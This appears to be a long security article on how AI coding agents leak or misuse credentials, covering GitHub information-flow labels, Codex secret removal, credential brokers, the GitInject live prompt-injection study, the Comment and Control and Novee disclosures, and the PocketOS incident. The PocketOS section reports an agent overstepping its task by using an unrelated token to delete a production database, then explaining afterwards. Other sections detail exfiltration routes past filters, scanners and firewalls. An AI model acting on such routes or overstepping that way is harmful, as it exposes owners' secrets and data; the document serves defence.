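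Maintainers can also keep the public comment but require approval before the write job runs. GitHub's FAQ describes a gate that pauses the run until a designated reviewer approves it. GitHub's infrastructure enforces the pause, so the agent can't bypass it. If the threat-detection job is enabled, it runs first, and the reviewer sees only what it has passed.

This approval gate would probably have stopped GitLost, because the issue openly asked for a private file and the reply quoted it. A reviewer would have more trouble catching an explanation that paraphrased private code, because nothing in the comment would show where the information came from. An organisation that automated its replies to save time may also not want to review them all.

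### Rules that track where data came from

Information-flow control lets software make this decision without judging the text. It attaches labels to data and enforces fixed rules about where labelled data can go. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* recommends this approach because security can't depend only on defences that work most of the time, such as model training and classifiers.

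GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the version on which GitHub builds its filters. Data from a private repository carries a secrecy tag that names the repository. An agent has a set of tags too, and it can read the data only if its set already includes the data's tag. Each output accepts data with certain tags. Let $S$ be the agent's tags, $L(d)$ the tags on a piece of data $d$, and $L(o)$ the tags that an output $o$ accepts. The standard rules are then

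$$\text{read } d \text{ only if } L(d) \subseteq S, \qquad \text{write to } o \text{ only if } S \subseteq L(o).$$

In GitLost, the private README would have the tag of its repository, so $L(d) = \{\text{testlocal}\}$. Anyone can read a public comment, so it should accept no secrecy tags, and $L(o) = \varnothing$. The agent's set $S$ has to contain `testlocal` to read the file and has to be empty to post the comment, so the agent can do either but not both in the same run, however the issue is worded.

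The configuration in Noma's test already included rules of this type, but the output rule was too permissive. According to GitHub's documentation, when a workflow's read scope is "all" or "public", the compiler sets the outputs to accept everything. When maintainers list particular repositories, the compiler adds matching tags to the outputs so the agent can still write after reading from them. A shorter list therefore wouldn't have stopped the leak if it included the private repository, because the configuration didn't check whether the output was public.

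The two protections named in pull request 45113 address that gap. One can restrict the agent's reads to public repositories, and the other takes the visibility of the output into account. The pull request adds the option for maintainers to disable both with the value `allow`, or to exempt listed tool servers from the visibility check alone. A workflow compiled in strict mode, which enforces tighter security settings, can't use `allow` but can still exempt listed servers.

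Maintainers may well want an exemption, because the labels apply to the whole run. Once a run is labelled private, the rules block even a harmless public reply, such as a note that the next release will fix the bug. Software can't easily identify which sentences depend on the private file, so it has to treat all of them as private. An organisation that turns off the protections to allow such replies also reopens the route that GitLost used.

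Tracking also depends on labelling the data. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. The agents published the images by mistake, and no attacker was involved. A screenshot taken on a developer's machine doesn't come from a repository, so it has no repository tag. A flow rule would stop it only if the system treated unlabelled files as private. The agent would then need permission to publish any image it had made, including those its user had asked for.

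## OpenAI Codex: secrets removed before the agent starts

Codex cloud, the hosted version of OpenAI's coding agent, lets a setup script use credentials, then removes them before the agent starts. GitHub's system instead keeps credentials on the runner throughout the run, in containers that the agent can't enter. GitLost worked because a gateway used a token on the agent's behalf, and the basic Codex design has no such gateway.

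### One task in two phases

OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes a task in this order:

1. Codex creates a container and checks out the repository.
2. The user's setup script installs whatever the project needs. The script has internet access and can read the user's secrets.
3. Codex removes the secrets and applies the agent's internet setting, which is off by default.
4. The agent edits code and runs commands and tests.
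5. Codex shows the user a diff, and the user can open a pull request.

Users can store a value as a secret or as an environment variable. Secrets have an extra layer of encryption, and only setup scripts can read them. Environment variables last for the whole task, so the agent and every command it runs can read them too. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an employee wrote that Codex passes secrets to the setup script in a file and deletes the file when setup ends. The employee said an earlier version kept secrets in environment variables for the whole task.

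Removing the secrets shrinks $C$, the set of actions that credentials permit, and turning off the internet shrinks $N$, the places the agent can send data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which hidden instructions in a GitHub issue lead Codex to send the last commit message to a stranger's server. That request fails when the internet is off. Users who need a connection can limit it to listed domains and to the HTTP methods that normally only read data. These limits protect less than staying offline, because a read request can still carry data in its URL.

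The setup phase is more exposed because it has both the secrets and internet access. Installing a package often runs code from the package's author, so a malicious package could steal the secrets before the agent starts. The agent can add to this risk by proposing a new dependency. If a maintainer merges the change, the next setup may install that package with the secrets present.

### A private dependency

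The user who started the forum thread had a Go program that needed modules from other private repositories. Codex could check out the main repository through its own GitHub connection, but it didn't share that access with the setup script, so the user stored a GitHub token as a secret. The setup script wrote the token into git's global settings, so git would use it for every GitHub address, and then downloaded the modules.

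At first this failed because the secret was missing when real tasks ran. The employee told users to keep the download and the git configuration inside the setup script, and another user confirmed that the secret now appeared there. The reply didn't include a step to remove the token from git's settings afterwards.

That step is necessary because the script has copied the token's value into git's settings, which are stored in an ordinary file. Removing the secret from the environment before the agent starts does not delete that copy. Package managers have the same problem. *Codex Cloud Environments* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the removal of secrets as preventing accidental leaks, but gives an example setup script that saves a registry token in the settings of npm, the JavaScript package manager.

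| What the setup script does with a token | What the agent finds |
|---|---|
| Uses it for a single command | Nothing, unless the command saves it |
| Exports it as a variable in its own session | Nothing, because the agent gets a new session |
| Adds it to `~/.bashrc`, a file that new sessions load | The token |
| Writes it into git's or npm's settings | The token |
| Downloads private code with it | The code, but not the token |

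OpenAI recommends using `~/.bashrc` for variables that should last into the agent phase. This is fine for ordinary values, but a secret saved there remains available to the agent. A program still running after setup may also hold a secret in memory, and the GitInject experiments include recovering a key from another process.

Caching can expose the leftover token to more people. OpenAI caches the container's state for up to 12 hours after setup so that later tasks start faster. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares this cache. An employee who has never seen the token could therefore start an agent that can read it.

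An offline agent can't use the token on GitHub, but it can copy the token into a file, which puts it in the diff. If the user doesn't notice the token and opens a pull request in a public repository, anyone can read it. An agent with internet access may be able to use the token directly, because OpenAI's preset list of domains for common dependencies includes github.com. As in GitLost, the damage then depends on how many repositories the token covers.

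The setup script can delete the git setting once the download finishes. The modules remain in Go's local cache, so the agent can still build the program offline. The script can also search the home directory for the token's exact value and stop if it finds a copy. This is the best time to search, because the script still has the value. The search would miss an encoded copy, and some tools encode the passwords they save. Changing the script makes Codex discard the cached container, but the team should still cancel a token that earlier agents could read.

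Another option, which the forum user considered, is to copy the dependency's source code into the main repository. Setup then needs no token, but someone has to update the copy by hand.

### Filtering variables on a developer's computer

The local version of Codex runs on the developer's computer and has no separate setup phase. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox blocks network access and limits writes to the current workspace by default. But the commands Codex runs can still inherit credentials from the developer's shell.

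Codex can filter environment variables before it starts a command. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, the developer chooses whether to begin with all variables, a small core set or none. An automatic filter can then remove every variable whose name contains `KEY`, `SECRET` or `TOKEN`. The developer can also exclude more names, set particular values and list the names to keep.

The default for Codex's automatic filter has changed. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* defines the filter but gives no default. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* listed it as on by default. By September, the Chinese-language edition, *示例配置*, listed it as off, with all variables inherited. Under those defaults, a command receives every credential in the developer's environment variables. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* still describes the filter as automatic, so a developer who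 relies on that guide may think Codex is removing tokens when it isn't. It's safer to set `ignore_default_excludes` to `false`, which turns on the filter regardless of the default.

### Removing suspicious names or keeping listed ones

Let $V$ be the variables in the shell, $D$ those whose names look like secrets, and $A$ those on a list of names to keep. The two approaches pass these variables to a command:

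$$V \setminus D \quad \text{(remove suspicious names)}, \qquad V \cap A \quad \text{(keep listed names)}.$$

If a new tool stores its password in a variable that nobody anticipated, a filter that removes suspicious names passes the variable on, while an allowlist drops it. *koda-sandbox 0.3.1*, the documentation for another sandbox, explains that the sandbox uses an allowlist because new frameworks keep introducing new names for credentials, so a list of suspicious names will always lag behind.

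The table compares OpenAI's automatic filter with a list that keeps only `PATH`, `HOME` and `HTTPS_PROXY`:

| Variable | Automatic filter | List of names to keep |
|---|---|---|
| `OPENAI_API_KEY`, a key for a model | Removes it | Removes it |
| `DATABASE_URL`, an address that may contain a password | Passes it on | Removes it |
| `KEYBOARD_LAYOUT`, a harmless setting | Removes it | Removes it |
| `JAVA_HOME`, the location of Java | Passes it on | Removes it, which may break a build |
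| `HTTPS_PROXY`, an address that may contain a password | Passes it on | Passes it on |

The filter's most serious mistake here is its handling of `DATABASE_URL`. It also removes credentials that commands need. Vaughan describes a GitHub issue about tools that failed to log in because Codex had removed their tokens, with no message explaining why.

The list will probably break more builds at first, because someone has to find every variable the project needs. *koda-sandbox* reduces this work by adding variables for particular tools, so a Rust build gets the location of Rust's files but a command that lists a directory doesn't. A list can still pass on a secret under an ordinary name. For example, *koda-sandbox* always keeps proxy settings, and if a company's proxy requires a login, the proxy address may include the password.

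The list is the better choice for an unattended agent because a missing variable usually causes an error that someone can fix, while an exposed credential may go unnoticed until someone misuses it.

### Copies that the filter doesn't reach

Both approaches control only the variables that a command receives when it starts. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, reports from two GitHub issues opened in July that local Codex also saved the shell's variables to a plain-text file, which it reuses to give later commands the same shell settings. Codex left only two variables out of the file, those that record the current and previous directories. An agent could therefore read a credential from the file even if the filter had removed it from the command's variables.

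OpenAI hadn't fixed this when Vaughan wrote on 20 July. Vaughan suggests restricting the file's permissions, which keeps out other users of the computer but not an agent running under the developer's own account. Codex takes snapshots by default, so a developer with credentials in the shell may prefer to turn the feature off and delete the old files.

Login shells can also bring credentials back, because they may load the developer's profile files, which often set the same variables again. OpenAI allows commands to use login shells by default, but developers can turn this off. Developers can also deny the agent read access to files such as `.env`, where many projects keep their passwords. As with git's settings in the cloud, they first have to know which files contain credentials.

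### Credential brokers

Some agents need to use a service while they work. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers who run an agent's environment themselves to keep external credentials out of it and use a credential broker where possible. GitHub's gateway is one such broker. OpenAI warns that fetching a secret from a secure store and placing it in the environment doesn't give the same protection, because the agent's code can then read it.

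Docker, which makes software for running containers, offers a broker for its cloud sandboxes. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* explains that a custom credential appears in the sandbox only as a placeholder. When a program sends a request to the approved host, Docker's proxy adds the real value.

Because the proxy decides by destination, the request doesn't even need to contain the placeholder. A test or an installed package can therefore use the credential just as the agent can. Let $C_{\text{token}}$ be everything the credential permits and $R$ the requests that the broker approves. The agent's power through the broker is

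$$C_{\text{broker}} = C_{\text{token}} \cap R.$$

Docker's custom credentials can specify a host but not a path on it, so $R$ includes every kind of request to that host. Suppose a team gives the agent a brokered token for its private package registry. If the token can also publish packages and the registry accepts uploads on the same host, a hijacked agent can publish a malicious version without reading the token. A token that can only download packages would prevent this, as would a broker that blocks uploads.

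As with GitHub's model proxy, the attacker loses access when the sandbox ends, but a malicious package published before then stays available until someone withdraws it.

Brokers also need careful setup. Docker makes a stored credential available to every cloud sandbox in the account unless the user limits it to one. Signing in to a service from inside a sandbox may leave a credential file there, and Docker warns that templates and snapshots can include this file. The effect is similar to that of a token left in a cached Codex container.

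The environment may still need one credential of its own. In OpenAI's setup, this is a key that connects the environment to OpenAI, and the agent's code can read it. The key allows only that connection, so an attacker who steals it gains much less than one who steals the developer's main key.

### Tests that need live services

Removing secrets causes little trouble when the task needs none, as with the documentation agent. It causes more for software that depends on other services. In *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a forum user describes a Python program that calls several language models and needs their API keys whenever it runs. Under the two-phase design, the agent can write this program but can't test it against the real models.

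In a reply, one user recommends having Codex run the unit tests, which check small parts of the program without outside services, and write integration tests for the developer to run later with real keys. The user is happy with this arrangement and often merges Codex's changes before reviewing them.

The agent never sees the keys this way, but a test written by a hijacked agent could still read them and send them out. The developer should therefore review the changes before running the integration tests, preferably with keys made for testing.

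The user with the Python program also considered storing the keys as ordinary environment variables. Live tests would require giving the agent internet access, because the keys are useless offline. The agent would then have both a credential and a way to send it out, which the two-phase design is meant to prevent. Accidental leaks would become more likely too. Vaughan cites a finding by GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, that about 3.2% of AI-assisted commits leak secrets, roughly twice the baseline rate. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference, but it's a good reason to keep valuable keys away from the agent.

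The user's last idea was to create keys only for Codex and discard them afterwards. This is a reasonable compromise if each key has a low spending limit, gives access only to test data and expires soon. A hijacked agent could still steal one, but the theft would do little damage.

Other tasks are harder to rearrange. In *Codex scheme for operations requiring secret access after "setup" runs*, a user calls the restriction an "almost immediate blocker" for projects with private dependencies, because the agent can't download a new version while it works. The user proposes an installation script that the agent can run without seeing the secret it uses. This would work like a broker and have a similar weakness. If the agent can edit the list of packages, it can make the script install a malicious package, whose code may then read the secret.

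Commit signing creates a different problem. The user with the Go program worked in repositories that accept only signed commits, and wanted the setup script to install a signing key. To sign the agent's finished work, the key would have to stay in the container while the agent ran, and a hijacked agent could use it to sign anything in the user's name. The user instead downloaded each finished change, signed it and uploaded it again. A trusted commit step outside the agent's container could check each change, then sign and upload it automatically.

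Other companies handle secrets differently. GitHub's *configure secrets and variables* explains that users can set environment variables for the scripts and tools that its Copilot cloud agent runs. In *Support Secrets in Cloud Agent Environment Setup Script*, a user of Cursor, another coding tool, reports that the token for a private package registry was missing during setup, but that the agent could install the packages once it started. This is the reverse of OpenAI's arrangement. It makes private dependencies easier to update, but a hijacked agent could access the registry token.

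## GitInject: what removing a stored token changed in live attacks

Ordinary GitHub Actions jobs can also leave a token in git's settings, because the standard step that downloads a repository stores one there by default. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents would find that token and give it to a stranger. When they turned off token storage, three of their nine attacks on pull-request workflows stopped working, and the agents still completed all five ordinary review tasks.

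The researchers released the paper in June 2026 and later revised it. Most of the agents they tested review code instead of changing it, but they run in the same kind of job and can reach the same token. They are also common. In September 2026, a search of GitHub returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's action for Claude Code, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI action. (An action is a ready-made step that a workflow can include.)

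### Attacks on real workflows

GitInject is open-source software that runs an attack on GitHub from start to finish:

1. It creates a temporary public repository with the workflow, some source code and any secrets the workflow needs.
2. It writes the injected instruction into a pull request, an issue or a file.
3. It opens the pull request or issue, which starts the real workflow on a real runner.
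4. When the workflow finishes, it collects the logs and checks what happened.
5. It deletes the repository.

The attacker is an outsider who can open pull requests and write issues and comments but has no rights in the repository. Nobody approves a run before it starts. Requiring a maintainer's approval would stop an attack only if the maintainer withheld it, because the agent would be just as exposed in an approved run.

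The researchers tried eleven named attacks on five workflows, using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack fits every workflow, so they tested 23 combinations, and 15 worked on at least one model. Those 15 were five of the ten combinations meant to steal credentials, five of the six meant to mislead a reviewer, one of the three meant to find private repositories, and all four meant to run up the owner's model bill. The researchers ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub it worked either every time or never.

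For most attacks, a script checked the repository afterwards, for example to see whether a comment contained the token. Attacks that misled the reviewer left no such evidence, so a language model judged whether the review had missed the planted flaw, and the researchers checked every judgment by hand.

The researchers used the vendors' published example GitHub workflows with one change. Under the usual trigger, GitHub doesn't give repository secrets to pull requests from forks, so they switched the Gemini workflow to `pull_request_target`, which does. Google documents this option with a security warning. The Claude and Codex review workflows kept the usual trigger, but they need a key to call the model, so a stranger's fork should start a working agent only in projects that have made the key available some other way. Fewer repositories are therefore probably exposed than the search counts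 suggest.

### What simulators missed

Researchers usually test prompt injection in a simulator, which gives the model imaginary tools with made-up results. Isbarov and colleagues ran three such simulators on 69 attack channels, each a combination of an attack, a model and a task. In live runs, the attack succeeded in 14 channels and failed in the other 55.

| Simulator | Working attacks it predicted (of 14) | Failed attacks it predicted would work (of 55) | Agreement with live runs |
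|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

InjecAgent and ToolEmu have the highest agreement, 79.7%, because they predicted failure every time and 55 of the 69 attacks failed. A security team that chose a simulator by agreement alone would pick one that identified no successful attacks.

The simulators missed attacks because the runner they simulated had no stored token. When the model followed the injected instruction and looked in git's settings, the simulator returned an empty result and recorded the attack as a failure. AgentDojo raised false alarms because it let the model read an environment variable or contact an outside server, which the real sandbox and network rules would have prevented.

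AgentDojo missed 71% of the working attacks in a set the researchers built from ten attack tasks. Six of those tasks depend on things that exist only on a real runner, so the 71% isn't a general error rate. The researchers don't blame the simulators, whose designers never meant to model GitHub's machines, and they expect that adding the runner's files would narrow the gap.

Live runs also ruled out an attack that looked serious. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, and one suggestion was to plant instructions in the error message of a failing test. An agent that repairs failing tests would read the message and move a release label to unreviewed code. This worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub omits information that the workflow checks before running. The result can therefore depend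 on which account is used in the test, which is also why it matters who opened the issue in Noma's GitLost demonstration.

### The token that checkout stores

The standard download step, `actions/checkout`, encodes the job's GitHub token before saving it in git's settings, but anyone can decode it without a key.

The researchers found this copy of the token only after three simpler attempts had failed. The Codex sandbox had removed the token from the environment of the agent's commands, and the network rules blocked outside servers. But the sandbox lets the agent read files, including git's settings. With GPT-4o mini, a request in the pull request's description was enough to make the agent read the token and publish it in a review comment. As in GitLost, the token leaked through a comment that the agent was supposed to write.

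Adding the line `persist-credentials: false` to the checkout step stops it from storing the token in git's settings. The protection doesn't depend on the model, because a hijacked agent that looks there finds no token. A workflow that later pushes changes has to give the token directly to the step that pushes them, which the five review tasks evidently didn't need.

Turning off token storage may not remove every copy of the token. Google's workflow already had it turned off, but a planted instruction file still led Gemini to a GitHub token in the runner's temporary directory. Maintainers who change this setting should also search the runner for the token's value before the agent starts, as with a Codex setup script.

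### A key left in the parent process

The Gemini workflow has another valuable credential, the key it uses to call Google's model. The Gemini CLI, the program that runs the agent, needs this key throughout the job. When the CLI starts a command for the agent, it removes the key from that command's environment variables. The command runs as a child process of the CLI, which still has the key.

Linux often lets the command read its parent's copy. Let $E_p$ be the credentials in the environment of process $p$, and $R$ the processes whose environments the agent's commands can read. Through this route, the agent can reach

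$$\bigcup_{p \in R} E_p.$$

Removing the key from the child process keeps it from the agent only if no other process the agent can read has a copy. Here the agent could read the parent process, which still had the key, and an injected instruction made the agent recover it from there.

The attack worked in every run on all three Gemini models when the instruction came in a `GEMINI.md` file, but failed in every run when the same instruction came in a pull request's description. The stripping was identical in both cases, so the models' refusal must have protected the key in the second.

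A stronger defence is to hold the key in a process that the agent's commands can't inspect, as GitHub Agentic Workflows does with its proxy container.

### A reviewer misled by an instruction file

When a workflow checks out a pull request for review, it also checks out any instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md`, that the contributor has added. The agent loads that file before it reads the rest of the change and gives the file the same authority as the owner's instructions.

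In one attack, the pull request added a security module to a web framework. The module took slightly longer to compare secret values when more of the value was correct, so an attacker could work out the secret by measuring the timing. The pull request also added a `CLAUDE.md` that excluded this kind of code from the review. Claude approved of the comparison and commented only on other matters. In a run without the file, Claude reported the flaw.

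This attack needs no credential, shell command or file change by the agent, so neither token stripping nor a path allowlist on the agent's output can stop it. GitHub's protected-file rules wouldn't help either, because they check changes an agent proposes, and this file arrives in an outside contributor's submission. The damage comes later, if a maintainer trusts the agent's review and merges the module.

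Maintainers could block pull requests that change instruction files, but this would also block legitimate updates. Starting the agent only when certain source files change is easier to bypass, because the attacker can change one of those files in the same pull request.

### What each defence stopped

The researchers compared defences using the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. Four steal a credential, four mislead a reviewer and one runs up the model bill. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see whether a defence made the agents less useful.

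| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that worked | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All nine |
| Checkout doesn't store the token | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 | Four misled reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the inflated bill |
| Restricted tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 | Four misled reviews, the inflated bill |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 | A stolen token and a misled review, both through the pull request's description; the inflated bill |
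| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None of these nine |
| The agent can advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 | All nine, though the agent can't merge the change |
| Token storage off, restricted tools and no Markdown files | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 | A misled review through the description, the inflated bill |
| The same three measures and the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | None of these nine |

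Turning off token storage was the only measure that didn't break any ordinary tasks, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout step, with or without an agent. The drop from nine successful attacks to six doesn't mean that risk fell by a third, because the researchers chose the nine attacks and a real attacker needs only one that works.

Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four credential thefts, because each required a shell command. It also blocked the one review task that needed a shell. The same restriction would block much more of the work of an agent that writes code, since it has to run compilers and tests.

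Removing Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file. The documentation agent couldn't use this defense because the pages it repairs are Markdown. Its maintainers could instead remove just the instruction files, but each vendor decides which files its agent loads, and the list keeps growing. The Gemini CLI also loads custom commands from TOML files, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers didn't test whether an attacker could use these.

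The author filter stopped all nine attacks by refusing to review outsiders' pull requests. It scored so well partly because every attack came from an outsider. An instruction file that a maintainer had already merged would still reach the agent.

The combined result follows from the separate ones. If $S_i$ is the set of attacks that survive defence $i$, an attack should survive the combination only if it survives every part:

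$$S_{\text{combined}} = S_{\text{storage}} \cap S_{\text{tools}} \cap S_{\text{Markdown}}.$$

That leaves the two attacks the researchers observed. It also means that, once the tools are restricted, turning off token storage prevents no further attacks in this set. It's still worth doing, because a tool restriction works only if the maintainers have anticipated every command that can read a file.

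Only the author filter stopped the attack that inflates the owner's bill. The attacker fills a pull request's description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asks for a long response. A run with Claude Opus 4.7 cost the owner $1.11 when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused. The researchers project $32 to $111 for a hundred such pull requests, before any limits that GitHub or the vendor imposes. Maintainers could add a size check before calling the model, though it would also reject some legitimate large pull requests.

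### Results by model

How the instruction arrived mattered more for some models than for others. The table leaves out the billing attack and two tests of Cline's workflow with GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Attacks that worked through pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
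| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted every attack in pull request and issue text, but only Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also resisted attacks in instruction files. They were the newest Claude and GPT models in the test, which suggests that vendors can train or prompt a model to distrust such files. The most capable Gemini model complied with both kinds of attack. Vendors have since released newer models, but the researchers warn against assuming that the next one will fix this weakness.

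An attack's wording seems to matter less than where it is placed. The researchers had a model write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All twenty worked in an instruction file but failed in a pull request's description.

Two attacks on Claude Code also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face when the instructions came in a file. On Hugging Face, a description alone was enough to steal the token in all five runs, although the same text failed on GitHub and GitLab. The researchers suspect that the agent on Hugging Face doesn't separate a contributor's text from the owner's instructions, but they didn't examine it closely enough to know.

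A score of zero in five runs is weak evidence of safety. The researchers use the Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of true rates that fit a small sample. For no successes in $n$ runs, the upper limit of the 95% interval is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z \approx 1.96.$$

With $n = 5$, this gives an upper bound of 43.4% on the true success rate. Fifty runs without a success would lower the bound to about 7%. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%.

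Attackers can keep opening pull requests, so an attack that fails in a few test runs may still succeed eventually. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent. The probability that five test runs all fail is $0.9^5$, or 59%, so the model would probably look safe. But an attacker who tried ten times would have a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of succeeding at least once. Results for defences that remove the credential are less sensitive to this problem, because repeated attempts can't recover a token that isn't there.

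### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published a set of attacks called Comment and Control, which exploit the same weaknesses in the vendors' own products. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him develop them. The attacker's instructions enter through GitHub and the stolen credentials leave the same way, so the attacker needs no server. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, all three vendors confirmed the findings.

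ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026) reproduces Guan's post. The table combines the post's account with the vendors' later changes that SecurityWeek reported.

| Product | Where the attacker wrote | What leaked | Vendor's response | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | The model key and a GitHub token | Blocked a command that lists processes; added security advice to the documentation | Other commands can read the same information |
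| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | The model key | Added warnings to the model's instructions | The agent kept the same tools |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | Called it a known limitation of the design and said it was exploring further restrictions | Other processes still held the credentials |

The Copilot attack is the most useful test of layered guardrails because GitHub had three in place. Copilot removed sensitive variables from the agent's shell, but the shell could still read them from its parent process and a tool server, the same flaw as in the Gemini CLI. GitHub also scanned the agent's changes for secrets, but an encoded copy of the credentials didn't match the scanner's patterns. A firewall limited outside connections, but it had to allow github.com, and the agent sent the credentials there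 in a file in its pull request.

A path allowlist checked before the push might have blocked that file. But an attacker who knew or guessed the permitted directory could have told the agent to put the file there, so removing the credentials would be more reliable.

To start the Copilot attack, someone had to assign the issue to the agent, though they would have seen only the issue's harmless visible text. The other two attacks could start automatically. GitHub withholds secrets from forks by default, which reduces the danger for workflows that start from pull requests, but Guan notes that some repositories override this default.

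GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan showed from Copilot's code that the filter was meant to prevent this kind of theft. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection." In its instructions for *Claude Code Security Review*, Anthropic now tells maintainers to use the action only on trusted pull requests and recommends requiring approval for all external contributors. Maintainers who follow this advice are protected but give up automatic review of strangers' code.

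Blocking a single command is a weak fix for the same reason that filtering suspicious variable names is. Guan recommends allowing only the few tools a reviewer needs. He didn't attempt a full bypass after Anthropic's change, but according to SecurityWeek, he thinks the attack still works in principle with a different payload.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE for these flaws. (Microsoft owns GitHub.) Maintainers who had pinned their workflows to an older version of an action could therefore easily have missed the need to update.

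### Novee's attacks on the vendors' own repositories

GitInject and Comment and Control leave open whether the vendors run their own agents more safely. Research by Elad Meged of Novee Security suggests they didn't always. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged stole secrets from repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI while their agents ran in default configurations. Meged presented the technical details at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, a single issue from an untrusted author could compromise an automated workflow.

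With Claude Code, hidden instructions in an issue could run code on the runner, which might expose tokens and let the attacker change the repository, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. The flaw in the Gemini CLI received the maximum severity score of 10.

Claude Code had another flaw in the allowlist for its web-fetching tool. Anthropic had approved huggingface.co, a site that hosts AI models. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the approval covered every path on the site, including repositories an attacker controlled, and these requests skipped both the permission prompt and the user's own tool restrictions. Hugging Face counts downloads, so a hijacked agent could encode stolen data in which files it requested, and the attacker could then read the data from the download counts.

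MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official entry for this flaw, is dated 23 June and classifies it partly as an overly permissive list of allowed inputs. Docker's credential broker can be too permissive in the same way. OSV rates the flaw as medium severity (6.0). To exploit it, an attacker first has to get untrusted text into Claude Code's context, and can then steal only what the agent can read.

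Anthropic fixed the Hugging Face flaw. GitLab's copy of Anthropic's advisory credits Novee and says users with standard automatic updates already have the fix. Anyone who updates manually, including a maintainer who has pinned a workflow to a particular version, needs Claude Code 2.1.163 or later.

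## PocketOS: an agent that found a token in a file and deleted a database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The database served the live system that customers use. The agent was trying to get past a problem in its own task, and it used a token it found in a file. Nobody had attacked the company or planted an instruction for the agent.

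The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the next day. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway, which hosted the database, confirmed that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete production data. The details of the task, the timing and the agent's explanation come only from Crane.

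### From a staging task to the production database

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database.

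The agent needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, and Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. This also deleted the volume's backups, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

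When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation fits the events, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion because the agent composed it afterward, in response to the question.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some new customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company kept billing them. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

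### The precautions PocketOS already had

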